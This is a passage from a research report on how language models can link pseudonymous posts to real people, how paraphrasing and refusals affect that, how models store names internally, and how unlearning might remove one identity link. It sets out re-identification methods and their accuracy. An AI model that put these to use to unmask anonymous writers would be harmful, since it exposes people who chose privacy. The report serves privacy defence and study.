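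In a larger experiment, the system had to find the forum account that belonged to a given LinkedIn profile. Recall is the share of people whose account it found, and precision is the share of its proposed matches that were correct. At 90% precision, recall was 68% with 1,000 candidate accounts and 55% with 89,000. An older statistical method, first used to match Netflix ratings to public film reviews, reached 0.1% recall on the full set.

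Every LinkedIn profile in that experiment had a matching account, which would not be true of an arbitrary group of people. Suppose a share π of people have a match. Let t be the fraction of them whom the system matches correctly, m the fraction whom it matches to the wrong account, and f the fraction of people without a match for whom it proposes one anyway. Then

precision = πt / (πt + πm + (1 − π)f).

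With made-up values of 0.5 for t, 0.05 for m and 0.01 for f, precision is 91% if everyone has a match. It falls to 32% if only one person in a hundred does, because false matches among the other 99 outnumber the correct ones. A system can keep its precision up by naming a match only when its confidence is very high. Lermen and colleagues tested their system on Reddit histories that they had split in two. They estimate that it could still find about 9% of the true matches at 90% precision if only one person in 10,000 had one.

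These results probably overstate the risk to a careful writer, because people who link a forum account to their LinkedIn profile aren't trying to hide and may reveal more in their posts than Tollvane would. The risk also depends heavily on the number of shared details. In another test, the researchers matched people's comments in a general film community to their comments in smaller ones. At 90% precision, the system found 3% of those who had mentioned one film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned at least ten. The lost gauge is a single shared detail, though a far rarer one than a popular film.

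Models can also match texts by the same writer without naming the writer. In *De-Anonymization at Scale via Tournament-Style Attribution*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) searched 147,367 reviews from another machine learning conference, ICLR, for ones by the same anonymous reviewer. Their system first shortlists 2,000 similar reviews. A model then runs a tournament, comparing the target review with small groups from the shortlist and advancing the most likely candidates to the next round. After five tournaments, the top five candidates included another review by the same person in 7 of 25 test cases (28%), and the top 20 did in 11 (44%). This is far above chance, but the test was small, and its cases came from only nine participants, who recognised their own reviews.

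Machine unlearning can remove only what is in the weights. Even if a developer erased everything a model had learned about Tollvane and oxbow_ledger, a search system built on that model could still retrieve the articles and posts and propose a match based on the gauge, because both texts would be in its prompt. Deleting the posts from the forum would hinder that system if no copies survived, but it would not change the weights.

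It isn't always clear whether a system worked out a match from the text or remembered it from training. Lermen and colleagues suspect that their models were trained on Hacker News and Reddit, and so may have been partly remembering. More reasoning effort improved the matches, which they take as some evidence that memory alone cannot explain the results. A later experiment by Desai and colleagues weakens that argument, because more effort also helped a model recall accounts it had only weakly memorized. A better check would be to repeat the matching with accounts created after the model's training ended.

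### Paraphrasing and refusals

Writers can disguise their text even if they can't change the model. Desai and colleagues told Gemini 4 Argon to rewrite each text twice, disguising the style but keeping the meaning, and then asked Opus 5.5 and Argon who had written the result. On the reviews that the six researchers contributed, both models' accuracy fell from about 41% to about 15%. On Reddit, accuracy fell from 17% to 10% for Opus 5.5 and from 10% to 7% for Argon. On papers, Opus 5.5's accuracy fell only from 35% to 31%, as one would expect if the subject matter reveals the authors.

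Rewriting protected well-known writers least. Opus 5.5 named the writers of 32 of the 34 original stories by people it rated very familiar, and it still named an average of 27.5 after the stories were rewritten. A faithful paraphrase of Tollvane's posts would remove "Granted" and "loans falling due" but keep the gauge and the eleven months. It would protect only the posts she rewrote, and would not change whatever lets Opus 5.5 imitate some of the Reddit users it recognises.

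A developer can instead train the model to decline. The models rarely declined when the researchers queried them through an API, which lets a program send requests directly to a model. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 refused most often, but still for under 2% of texts. Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 14 of the 1,258 Reddit comments when the researchers sent them through the API, and for 323 when they used Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers.

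Desai and colleagues examined this gap with 500 of the comments, chosen to include more writers whom Fable 5.2 had learned a lot about. They replaced Claude Code's standing instructions with their own and turned off its tools, so neither accounts for the difference. Fable 5.2 offered 480 names through the API, of which 181 were right, and 291 through Claude Code, of which 145 were right. The refusals removed far more wrong answers than right ones, which fits the reason the model usually gave, that naming the wrong person could do harm. It mentioned privacy much less often.

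The wording of the question also affected the results. The main prompt asked for evidence and reasoning before the name. When the researchers asked only which Reddit user had written the comment, Fable 5.2 gave 157 correct names through the API and 22 through Claude Code. A tester who used only the short question in Claude Code might have concluded that the model could recognise hardly any of these writers, although it could name the writers of at least 181 of the 500 comments.

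## How a model represents one person under several names

How much a developer would lose by cutting the link between Ruth Tollvane and oxbow_ledger depends on how the model stores that link. Most research on storage covers a simpler case, in which a prompt names a well-known subject and the model completes a fact about it. Researchers have traced in some detail how the model gets from the name to the answer, and some of their findings extend to people with several names.

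### From a name to a fact

Each layer of a language model has two main parts. Attention brings information from earlier tokens to later ones. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then processes each token separately. It contains thousands of neurons, each of which responds to some pattern in its input by adding a multiple of one fixed list of numbers to the token's activations. If h(i, l) stands for the activations of token i after layer l, then

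h(i, l) = h(i, l − 1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l),

where a is what attention adds and m is what the MLP adds. Researchers can therefore delete or swap a single contribution and see whether the answer changes.

Meng and colleagues introduced a method of this kind, causal tracing, in 2022. It runs the model three times on a prompt such as "Ruth Tollvane works for." The first run is normal, and the researcher saves all the activations. In the second, random noise added to the tokens of the name makes the right answer much less likely. The third run has the same noise, but the researcher restores one saved activation. The indirect effect of that activation is

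IE = p(right answer, restored) − p(right answer, noise only).

If the noise cuts the probability of "Harrowmere" to 2% and restoring one activation raises it to 22%, the effect is 20 percentage points. In GPT models, Meng and colleagues found large effects in the MLPs at the last token of the name, and several methods for editing facts target the weights of those MLPs.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, worked out the steps between a prompt and the model's answer. They gave GPT-2 and GPT-J about 1,200 prompts each, such as "Beats Music is owned by," which the models completed with "Apple."

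A name usually spans several tokens. "Pietro Mennea," for example, becomes "Piet," "ro," "Men" and "nea." The model gathers information about the person at the last token, the only one that can draw on all the others. Geva and colleagues listed the 50 tokens that the activations at this position most strongly favoured. For Iron Man, they included "Marvel," "armor" and "Stark." In the upper layers, close to half of the listed tokens also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. This share fell by about 88% when the researchers switched off the MLPs in ten consecutive early layers of GPT-2, compared with less than 30% when they switched off attention.

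The final token of the prompt then receives information about which attribute is requested, followed by the fact itself. Blocking attention from the final token to the name in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words cut it by 35 to 45%, at earlier layers. For 68% of the prompts in GPT-2, attention in at least one layer added an update in which the eventual answer ranked first. At the name, the same answer ranked about 1,000th on average, so this step selects one attribute from many.

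When a name comes before the question in a prompt, the model gathers the attributes attached to that name before it processes the question, because a token can draw only on earlier tokens. If a model has attached oxbow_ledger's complaints to the name "Ruth Tollvane," it may therefore gather them even when the user asks only where she works.

Later work supports this outline but complicates the question of where the facts are. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated causal tracing on newer models. Early MLPs again had the largest effects in GPT and LLaMA models, but early attention had the largest effects in Qwen and DeepSeek models. The result for Qwen and DeepSeek is less secure because restoring attention had a large effect, but cutting it out of the restored run changed little. The two findings agreed only after Choe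 and colleagues switched to a method that blocks attention completely. The DeepSeek model in their main comparison is also a retrained Qwen model, so it provides little independent confirmation.

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, tested which layers a model needs to recall a given fact. They took prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" and passed the activations for her name through only some of the layers. In the layers they skipped, they substituted activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German," it did not need the skipped layers. On average, LLaMA 3.1 8B no longer needed to process the name after about layer 5 of 32, and Qwen3 8B after about layer 8 of 36. Almost every fact needed several layers, which were often not adjacent.

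For about 80% of the facts, Hochman and colleagues also found a second set of layers that could produce the answer, usually deeper in the model. They don't know whether the model normally uses these layers. They searched for only one alternative per fact, so there may be more. Disabling the layers where a tracing experiment finds a link may therefore not be enough to remove it.

### Recognising a name and resolving a description

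A model may detect whether it has information about a name before it recalls anything specific. Gemma 2 models have internal features (patterns in the activations) that are active for entities the model can recall facts about, and others that are active for entities it can't. The same features respond to films, cities, songs and sports players. Strengthening an "unknown" feature can make a chat model decline a question about a famous player, and strengthening a "known" one can make it invent details about someone who doesn't exist.

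Like the familiarity ratings that Desai and colleagues collected, these features don't show whether the model has connected two names. If an unlearning method only activated the "unknown" feature for oxbow_ledger, the model might reply that it had never heard of the account even though the link was still in its weights.

A description needs an extra step, because the model has to work out whom it refers to. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran and colleagues, 2024) studied this with prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is." The model has to get from "the performer of Imagine" to John Lennon, and then to Yoko Ono. Biran and colleagues found that the activations at the end of the description come to represent Lennon in the early layers, and that the second step follows in later ones. The model sometimes fails because it identifies Lennon too late, when the remaining layers no longer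 hold the fact about his wife. The researchers copied activations from a later layer back into an earlier one, which gave the model another pass through the layers it needed. They tried many pairs of layers, and for up to 66% of the questions that a model had got wrong, at least one transfer produced the right answer. Because any success counted, that figure is an upper limit on what the transfer can repair.

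An alias could work the same way. A model asked where oxbow_ledger works might first retrieve the name Ruth Tollvane and then her employer. A description such as "the hydrologist who waited eleven months for a new gauge" would be harder to resolve, since the model has to combine several clues to identify the person, and few layers may then remain to retrieve her employer.

Current models often avoid this limit by writing a reasoning trace. Once the model has written "this may be Ruth Tollvane" in the trace, her name is part of its input, and the model can use it from the first layer onwards when computing the next tokens.

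### Do different names lead to the same place?

The best evidence that several names can lead to one internal representation comes from Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*. They looked for "entity cells," single neurons that respond to one person or thing. For each of 200 popular entities, they gave Qwen2.5-7B prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump," and recorded every MLP neuron at the last token of the name. Each neuron's score was

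S = (mean response)² / (standard deviation of the responses),

which is high when the neuron responds strongly and about equally to all the prompts. For 99% of the entities, the top neuron was in the first six of the model's 28 layers.

The researchers then tested whether these neurons affect what the model recalls. When they multiplied the output of the Obama neuron by −3, the model's score for recalling facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.12, while its score for Trump stayed at 0.996. They found a comparable effect for 131 of the 200 entities. In a second test, they took questions that the model answered correctly, replaced the name in each with "X", and activated the entity's neuron at that position. The right answer was among the model's five most probable next tokens 63% of the time, compared with 2% when they activated a different entity's neuron.

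Most of the altered spellings and phrasings of "Barack Obama" led to the same top neuron as the original. "FBI" and its full form also shared a top neuron, as did "Paris" written in several scripts. Yona and colleagues conclude that the neurons give access to an entity's identity rather than a particular string of characters.

Some of the neurons the researchers list may respond partly to the last word of a name. Troy shares a neuron with Helen of Troy, Madrid with the football club Atlético de Madrid, and Japan with the Empire of Japan. Each pair ends in the same word, and the researchers measured the neurons at the end of the name. But the shared word can't be the whole explanation, because Mexico and New Mexico have different neurons, and the neuron for Paris responds to the city's name in scripts that share no letters.

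None of the three name tests used a pseudonym, which may have nothing in common with the person's usual name. The 200 entities include Mark Twain but not his legal name, Samuel Clemens. The pattern is also much weaker outside the Qwen family. In four other models, only 33 to 40 of the 200 neurons passed the first test. When the researchers varied the names given to those models, the same neuron ranked first in only 30 to 50% of trials, with only ten trials for each kind of variation.

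Models' answers also suggest that they link some kinds of names more easily than others. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether a model gives the same answer when only the subject's name changes. Answers were most consistent when the names differed only in spelling details such as punctuation, capital letters or accents. They were less consistent when the new name contained an error, and least consistent when it was an alternative name or an abbreviation. Long alternative names did better than shorter ones, possibly because they contain more clues. Larger models were often more consistent, but even strong commercial models gave different answers for some names.

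*On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) finds a similar pattern in the activations. Activations for mentions of an entity form a separate cluster when texts use much the same name each time, but when the names vary a lot, they overlap with those for other entities and the model's predictions are less consistent. This suggests that a pseudonym like oxbow_ledger is among the names least likely to share a representation with the person's usual name, unless many training texts connect the two.

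Lists of aliases mix different kinds of name, so tests that use them need care. *Same Entity, Different Script* (2026) compares how models handle names in Latin and Devanagari script. The test was meant to compare two spellings of one name, and its first set of examples took aliases from Wikidata. That public database does not record which alias in one language corresponds to which in another, so some pairs contained two different names for the same person. The researchers had to rebuild the set and check every item by hand, which left 601 examples. A test of pseudonyms should instead keep the different names and exclude respellings, because respellings would make the model look better at connecting names than it is.

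### Can a single neuron hold a person?

If Tollvane had an entity cell of her own, a developer might have an obvious place to intervene. Two groups argued in late 2026 that neurons are easier to interpret than most of the field had assumed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay for the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as two "poles." He estimates that about 90% of the poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7% or so have two related jobs. He does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%. He describes these as rough figures from preliminary audits and says they depend on how one counts weak activations.

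Cammarata describes a neuron that responds mainly to Donald Trump but also weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him. Switching it off to remove Trump from the model could therefore also affect what the model outputs about those people.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study published by Anthropic, examined both what activates neurons and what they add to a model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once, but the same neuron can still contribute to unrelated facts on different occasions. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" when the prompt is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and also when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. A neuron that adds "Ruth" would be just as easy to describe, but it would be of little use for removing one particular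 Ruth, because many people share the name.

Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of them represent concepts related to the fact. This seems to conflict with the result for Obama, where changing one neuron was enough. Part of the explanation may be that multiplying a neuron's output by −3 pushes the activations in the opposite direction instead of only switching the neuron off. Yona and colleagues also chose very popular entities, and they acknowledge that even for these, single-neuron effects are common but not universal.

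Neurons are still useful units for studying a link. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that describing a model's computation takes no more neurons than features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to split activations into simpler parts. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, reached a similar conclusion about sparsity. In the model they tested, keeping only the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in the selected parts of each layer raised the prediction loss by just 2.9%.

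But a small share of a large model's neurons can still be a large number of neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same 2.9% increase in 23 models of different sizes. The largest Gemma 3 model needed a smaller share of its neurons per token than the smallest (21.5% versus 37.9%), but about twenty times as many neurons.

There are also too few neurons for each person to have their own. Qwen2.5-7B has 18,944 MLP neurons per layer, or about 114,000 in the six layers that contain nearly all its entity cells. English Wikipedia alone has articles about more than a million people. A model probably represents an obscure hydrologist through a combination of neurons that it also uses to represent other people, such as neurons for her first name, for hydrology or for complaints about public bodies. Switching off any of these neurons would also affect how the model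 represents the other people who share it.

### Two ways to store the link

A model could store an identity link as a shared representation, with both names leading to the same pattern of activations and all the facts attached to that pattern. If h(n) stands for the activations at the last token of a name n after the early layers, the hypothesis is that

h(oxbow_ledger) ≈ h(Ruth Tollvane).

The later layers can then extract the same information from either name. This corresponds to merging two nodes in the knowledge graph.

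The hypothesis predicts that the link can be located in the early layers that turn each name into the shared pattern, and that simply removing it there would do harm. In the earlier example, the model had learned 40 facts from oxbow_ledger's posts and 25 from Tollvane's articles. Suppose a developer changes the early layers so that "oxbow_ledger" no longer leads to the shared pattern. The pseudonym would then lead to none of the 65 facts, but Tollvane's name would still lead to all of them, including the complaints about flood warnings. A user could no longer get her name from the pseudonym, but could still get her private opinions by asking about her. Damaging the shared pattern would remove those opinions, along with her employer and everything else the model had learned about her. To separate the two identities properly, the developer would have to build a second pattern and move the 40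 facts from the posts to it.

The other hypothesis is that the model has many separate correlations instead of a common pattern. One might lead from "oxbow_ledger" to "Ruth Tollvane," another from her name to the pseudonym, and others directly from her name to particular complaints. The model could still answer questions that connect the two identities by following two correlations in a row, as it does for questions about the performer of "Imagine."

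On this view, a developer could remove the identity link precisely. Removing the correlation from the pseudonym to the name would leave the 40 facts under one name and the 25 under the other. But it would be hard to find every correlation that has to be removed. If the model has also learned to associate Tollvane directly with complaints about flood warnings, that association would remain after both name-to-name correlations were removed. The developer might have to deal with as many as 65 carried-over facts one at a time.

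In Llama 2 models, some neurons appear to be tied to a relation rather than an entity, so they affect recall of one type of fact about many subjects. If a model had such neurons for "is the pseudonym of," a developer could disable them. This might weaken the link to Tollvane, but it would also damage the model's ability to connect George Eliot with Mary Ann Evans.

A researcher could test the two hypotheses by running the prompt "oxbow_ledger works for" and replacing the activations at the end of the pseudonym with those for Ruth Tollvane, then with those for other hydrologists. If the names share a representation, Tollvane's activations should change the answer very little, while another hydrologist's should change it a good deal. If the model instead retrieves her name first and then her employer, Tollvane's activations should still produce "Harrowmere," but they should differ from the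 pseudonym's original activations. The researcher therefore has to compare the activations as well as the answers.

The existing evidence fits a mixture of the two. Spelling variants of a famous name seem to share a representation, at least in Qwen2.5, whereas alternative names behave more like separate entries with a weaker connection. Hochman and colleagues also looked for activations from which a model can write out the full name of the entity that a name refers to. They found such activations on only 13% of the main routes to a fact in LLaMA and 9% in Qwen, which suggests that recall does not usually depend on explicitly identifying the entity. This is only weak evidence against a shared representation, because two names could share a pattern from which the model cannot write out either name.

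For a little-known pseudonym, a model seems more likely to have learned separate correlations than a shared representation, since the training data would give it few chances to learn that the two names are interchangeable. This could well be different for a famous pen name. Nobody appears to have tested either kind of pair by exchanging activations.

### The reversal curse

The strongest evidence for separate correlations is that a model can learn a fact in one order without learning it in the other. In 2023 Berglund and colleagues trained GPT-3 and Llama models on invented statements that connect a name with a description, such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*." When asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, models that had seen the statement only in that order gave Hawthorne's name no higher a probability than a random name. They called this failure the reversal curse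 and also found it with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent's name, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time.

The training penalty helps explain the failure. Suppose a moderator writes "oxbow_ledger is Ruth Tollvane." Training on that sentence lowers

−log p("Ruth Tollvane" | "oxbow_ledger is"),

which strengthens the step from the pseudonym to the name. The sentence contains no point at which the model has to predict "oxbow_ledger" after reading "Ruth Tollvane," so nothing in the penalty directly strengthens the opposite step. If learning the sentence had merged the two names into a shared representation, both directions would have improved together.

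The result has limits. Berglund and colleagues taught the models new facts in a short round of extra training, whereas a link that appears in many documents will usually appear in both orders. The models also failed only when recalling a statement from their weights, and could easily reverse one given in the prompt. The models are old, although the training penalty still works the same way.

A developer may therefore have to remove a link in both directions. If the forget set contains only sentences that run from the pseudonym to the name, an unlearning method may weaken the link in that direction but leave the link from the name to the pseudonym intact. Sun and colleagues found a similar pattern with people and their attributes.

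A missing direction also gives Tollvane less protection than it might seem to. Suppose the model can go from oxbow_ledger to her name but not from her name to oxbow_ledger. A colleague who asks for her username won't learn it. But if the colleague suspects that she posts on the river forum, they can ask the model who is behind each of the forum's usernames, because that is the direction it has learned.

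## Unlearning methods applied to links

A developer who wanted a model to stop linking Ruth Tollvane to the pseudonym oxbow_ledger would probably start with an established unlearning method. Most of these methods train the model further on a forget set of questions and answers to make those answers less likely. Apparently nobody has tried them on two names for one person, so any estimate of how well they would remove an identity link is based on how they work and on experiments with other targets.

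### The main objectives

The simplest method, gradient ascent, runs ordinary training backwards. Let x be a question, y its answer in the forget set, and p(y | x) the probability that the model gives to that answer. Training lowers the penalty −log p(y | x), whereas gradient ascent raises it, which amounts to minimising

log p(y | x), averaged over the forget set.

Gradient ascent uses the forget set only as a record of which words followed which question. Before picking a token, the model scores every possible token and converts the scores into probabilities. Gradient ascent lowers the score of the listed token w in proportion to 1 − p(w) and raises the score of every other token v in proportion to p(v), so the most likely alternatives gain the most. Suppose the model continues "oxbow_ledger is" with "Ruth" 60% of the time and with "a," as in "a hydrologist at Harrowmere," 30% of the time.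 Training against "Ruth" raises the score of "a" more than that of any other token, so the model may start giving Ruth Tollvane's job instead of her name.

The penalty in gradient ascent has no upper limit, so training has no natural stopping point and eventually damages the rest of the model. *Opt-Out* (Choi, Rim and colleagues, 2025) compared several objectives for removing everything a model has learned about an entity. Gradient ascent alone reduced Llama 3.1 8B's average score on eight general benchmarks from 64.7% to 33.8%. *FAME* (2025), by contrast, reports that gradient ascent was too weak to meaningfully change the weights of a 3-billion-parameter model.

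Gradient difference adds a term for the retain set. The developer minimises

(average of log p(y | x) over the forget set) + (average of −log p(y | x) over the retain set),

so the model trains against the forget answers and towards the retain answers. A common variant replaces the second term with a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, which compares the model with its original version p₀ on each retain prompt:

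Σ p₀(w | x) log [p₀(w | x) / p(w | x)], summed over all possible next tokens w.

The KL penalty is zero when the original and unlearned models make identical predictions on the retain set, and it grows as their predictions diverge. It preserves all of the original model's predictions on those prompts, which is a drawback when removing a link. If the original model sometimes gave oxbow_ledger's opinions in answer to a retain-set question about Tollvane, the penalty preserves those opinions too.

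Negative preference optimisation (NPO) weakens the forgetting signal as it takes effect. Its objective is

−log σ(−β log [p(y | x) / p₀(y | x)]), averaged over the forget set,

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) and β is a setting. If r is the ratio p(y | x) / p₀(y | x), the objective equals log(1 + r^β), and each update is the gradient ascent update multiplied by

β r^β / (1 + r^β).

With β = 1, the multiplier starts at one half and falls to about 0.01 once the answer is a hundred times less likely than it was originally. This slows the damage but does not prevent it. Choi and colleagues' original model scored 51.2 for retained knowledge. It scored zero after NPO alone and 46.6 after NPO with training on retain answers.

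All three objectives start from particular wordings, so their effect on other questions depends on how much those questions rely on the same weights. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Confess What You Know*, estimate the effect of one step of gradient ascent on the penalty for another set of questions q as

ΔL(q) ≈ η (g_F · g_q),

where η is the step size and g_F and g_q are the gradients for the forget set and for q. If the product is close to zero, the step leaves the answers to q alone.

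Kim and colleagues tested this on TOFU, a benchmark that Maini and colleagues published in 2024, with 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. They taught a model ten facts about each of 20 authors, then used gradient ascent on five of the ten. After 60 steps, the average probability of the targeted answers fell from 0.995 to 0.312. It fell to 0.624 for the other five facts about the same authors and to 0.658 for facts about other authors. Most of the drop in the untargeted facts was therefore general damage, and the forgetting hardly spread to other facts about the same author. By the same reasoning, training against "oxbow_ledger is Ruth Tollvane" would probably not stop the model from attributing the forum complaints to Tollvane.

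Other methods change the model's activations instead of targeting an answer. In Geometric Unlearning, Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Less is More*, first record the activations for prompts that the model answers with a refusal or with uncertainty. They compute the mean μ of these activations and the few directions in which they vary most. They then write prompts that contain the target's name, and average the activations around the name to get z. In simplified form, training minimises

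‖z − μ‖² + 2‖d‖² / ‖z − μ‖²,

where d is the part of z − μ that points outside those few directions. The first term pulls the activations for the name towards the average "I'm not sure" state, and the second penalises any remaining difference that is untypical of that state. KL penalties protect other names and the rest of each prompt. *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (2026) also works on activations, by suppressing a direction associated with the target.

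Because the signal comes from the name, the method depends less on how the answer is worded and more on how the person is named. Tan and colleagues warn that it may work less well on aliases and indirect mentions. It is also not selective enough to remove only a link. If a developer applied it to "Ruth Tollvane," it would push the model towards uncertainty about her employer as well as her pseudonym.

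Name-swapping is probably the closest existing idea to removing a link. A 2023 method for making a model forget Harry Potter introduced it, and Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter*, developed it further. They take a text about a person, replace the name with 20 others in turn, and record what the original model predicts each time. After changing the names back in the predictions, they average them and train the model to make the same predictions for the real name. The objective is

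KL(average of p₀ over the swapped names ‖ p for the real name).

A developer could do this with "oxbow_ledger is" and 20 other usernames, so that the model would treat oxbow_ledger as an unfamiliar username, roughly as a model retrained without the link would. Liu and colleagues assume that the name comes before the fact, so the developer would need separate texts that start from "Ruth Tollvane." The method also removes whatever the training texts say about the swapped name, so those texts would have to contain little besides the link.

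### A forget set and a retain set for one link

A small part of the data for Tollvane's case might look like this:

| Question | Original model's answer | Set |
|---|---|---|
| Who is oxbow_ledger? | Ruth Tollvane | Forget |
| What username does Ruth Tollvane post under? | oxbow_ledger | Forget |
| Where does oxbow_ledger work? | The Harrowmere river authority | Forget |
| What does Ruth Tollvane complain about? | How river authorities issue flood warnings | Forget |
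| Where does Ruth Tollvane work? | The Harrowmere river authority | Retain |
| What does oxbow_ledger complain about? | How river authorities issue flood warnings | Retain |
| What does Ruth Tollvane write about? | River gauges and flood forecasts | Retain |
| Who was George Eliot? | Mary Ann Evans | Retain |

The full sets would include several wordings of each of the 65 facts, and the retain set would also cover other hydrologists, other forum users and well-known pen names.

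Deleting all information about Ruth Tollvane would be simpler than deleting only her link to oxbow_ledger, because every question containing her name would go in the forget set. The model could then pass by answering incorrectly whenever her name appeared. The same shortcut would work for deleting all information about oxbow_ledger. When only the link is to be deleted, both names appear in both the forget set and the retain set, as do the employer and the complaints.

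No combination of separate changes to the names and the facts can solve this. Suppose unlearning lowered the score of each answer by an amount a for the name in the question plus an amount b for the fact. The two answers to keep would lose

a(Tollvane) + b(employer) + a(oxbow_ledger) + b(complaints)

in total, and the two answers to delete would lose exactly the same total. The method has to make changes that depend on the combination of name and fact. Language models can represent such combinations, but an unlearning method that mostly weakens the response to a name will fail here even if it deletes whole people well.

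The conflict is worse if the model uses one shared representation for both names. The gradient for forgetting oxbow_ledger's employer would closely resemble the gradient for forgetting Tollvane's, and by Kim and colleagues' formula, each step that removed one would also remove the other. Training on the retain set would push the model back toward the answer, and the forget and retain terms could largely cancel out.

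TOFU does not test for any of this. Each author has one name, and all questions about an author are in the same set. A method succeeds if the resulting model resembles one trained only on the other authors. *GONE* (2026) comes closer because it requires removing a single triple from a knowledge graph while preserving what the model knows about neighbouring entities. It also checks whether the model still gives the fact when a question reverses the relation or requires several steps of reasoning. But its triples are ordinary facts or associations, and removing one does not require the model to divide a person's remaining facts between two names.

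### Evidence from deleting whole people

In *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Ma, Feng and colleagues (2025) found that a major factor in deleting an entity is how much of the model's knowledge about it the forget set covers. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on TOFU, so they had a complete list of what it had learned about each author. They then tried to delete authors with two kinds of forget set. One contained all 20 TOFU questions and answers about the author. The other contained 20 that the model wrote itself when given only the author's name.

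Of the five methods, NPO with retain training did best on the complete list (0.53) and worst on the model's own questions (0.09). These scores come from a statistical test where a higher score means that the model is harder to distinguish from one that never saw the author. When Ma and colleagues replaced some of the model's questions with real ones and kept the total at 20, most methods improved without doing more harm. Generating extra questions was less efficient, since going from 20 to 40 raised their coverage measure only from 0.31 to 0.41 and took more than five times as many rounds of questioning. Larger sets also reduced the model's general ability with four of the five methods.

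Good coverage of a link would be harder. A model that writes questions about Ruth Tollvane may never mention her pseudonym, even if it would give the pseudonym when asked. Yamashita and colleagues describe a partial remedy, prompting the model with a list of relation types instead of letting it choose what to mention. A developer could add "posts under the name" to the list. According to *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026), most methods for removing entities assume that a forget set already exists.

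Ma and colleagues also conclude that entities learned through fine-tuning are more vulnerable to unlearning than those from a model's original training. When they deleted an invented person, three of the five methods damaged the model's knowledge of other invented people more than its general knowledge. They found no such difference when they deleted a celebrity. This comparison supports the conclusion only indirectly, because it measures damage to other knowledge and not how easily the target is removed. The conclusion is still plausible, because fine-tuning teaches a fact in a few passes and usually in one format, while the original training may have presented it in hundreds of documents. Researchers who tested unlearning on an invented pseudonym taught by fine-tuning would probably overestimate how easily real ones can be removed.

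Choi and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing 20 entities with very popular Wikipedia pages, which models learn about in their original training. GPT-4o turned the pages into 15,651 forget questions. The retain set has 90,954 questions about 144 people whose pages link to and from the targets' pages. The researchers' method, Opt-Out, combines NPO and retain training with a penalty on how far the weights move from their original values. Over five deletions in Llama 3.1 8B, it raised the average forgetting score from 45.5 to 87.8 and lowered the retention score from 51.2 to 46.6.

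When Choi and colleagues left related people out of the retain set and used only general instructions, forgetting was about as good but retention was much worse. For Tollvane, the equivalent of those related people would be her own articles and posts. These are easy to collect, but they are far closer to what the model must forget than one celebrity is to another. There is also much less material for her, with 65 facts compared with an average of nearly 800 forget questions for each of Choi and colleagues' targets.

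A successful deletion can still leave implicit knowledge behind. Parii, van Osch and Sun (2025) built a benchmark called UnlearnPII to test for it in *Machine Unlearning of Personally Identifiable Information in Large Language Models*. The benchmark has ten questions and answers for each of 225 invented people, covering details such as phone numbers, diseases and usernames. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on these details and then tried to remove a tenth of the people in the training set. They then asked the model the original questions, reworded versions, questions that use one detail to ask for another, and questions that reverse a relation. The table gives the percentage of questions that still produced the right detail.

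| Method | Original | Reworded | Detail to detail | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never trained on these people | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| PERMUtok | 0.5 | 1.2 | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| PERMU | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3.6 | 12.3 |
| Gradient difference | 13.7 | 18.9 | 7.6 | 10.5 |
| "I don't know" training with KL | 25.0 | 75.5 | 60.4 | 27.5 |
| NPO with KL | 76.9 | 78.8 | 50.9 | 31.5 |

"I don't know" training blocked three quarters of the original questions but only a quarter of the reworded ones, the clearest example of a method that depends on wording. PERMU and PERMUtok did much better. Both corrupt the person's name in a question, compare the model's predictions before and after the change, and train against answers that depend on the name. PERMU adds noise to the numbers that represent the name, while PERMUtok replaces the name's tokens. PERMU almost eliminated correct answers to the original questions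 but left 12.3% of the reversed ones.

The reversed questions matter most for Tollvane, because a link that survives in one direction can still expose her. Parii and colleagues also tested PERMUtok on Qwen2.5 models. In the 7-billion-weight model, correct answers fell from 99% to under 3% on the original questions, but only from 24.5% to 15% on reversed questions. In the 32-billion-weight model, correct answers to reversed questions fell further, from 39.5% to 3.5%. Parii and colleagues consider the benefit of size tentative, partly because the models had not learned the details equally well to begin with.

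After PERMUtok, the Llama model no longer gave most types of detail in answer to original or reworded questions, but it still gave 9% of occupations and 6.7% of diseases. Parii and colleagues suggest that occupations and diseases are harder to remove because they are associated with many other facts. Someone's occupation is a clue to their education and skills, while their phone number reveals very little. The details that connect Tollvane to oxbow_ledger, such as her field and opinions, are more like an occupation than a phone number.

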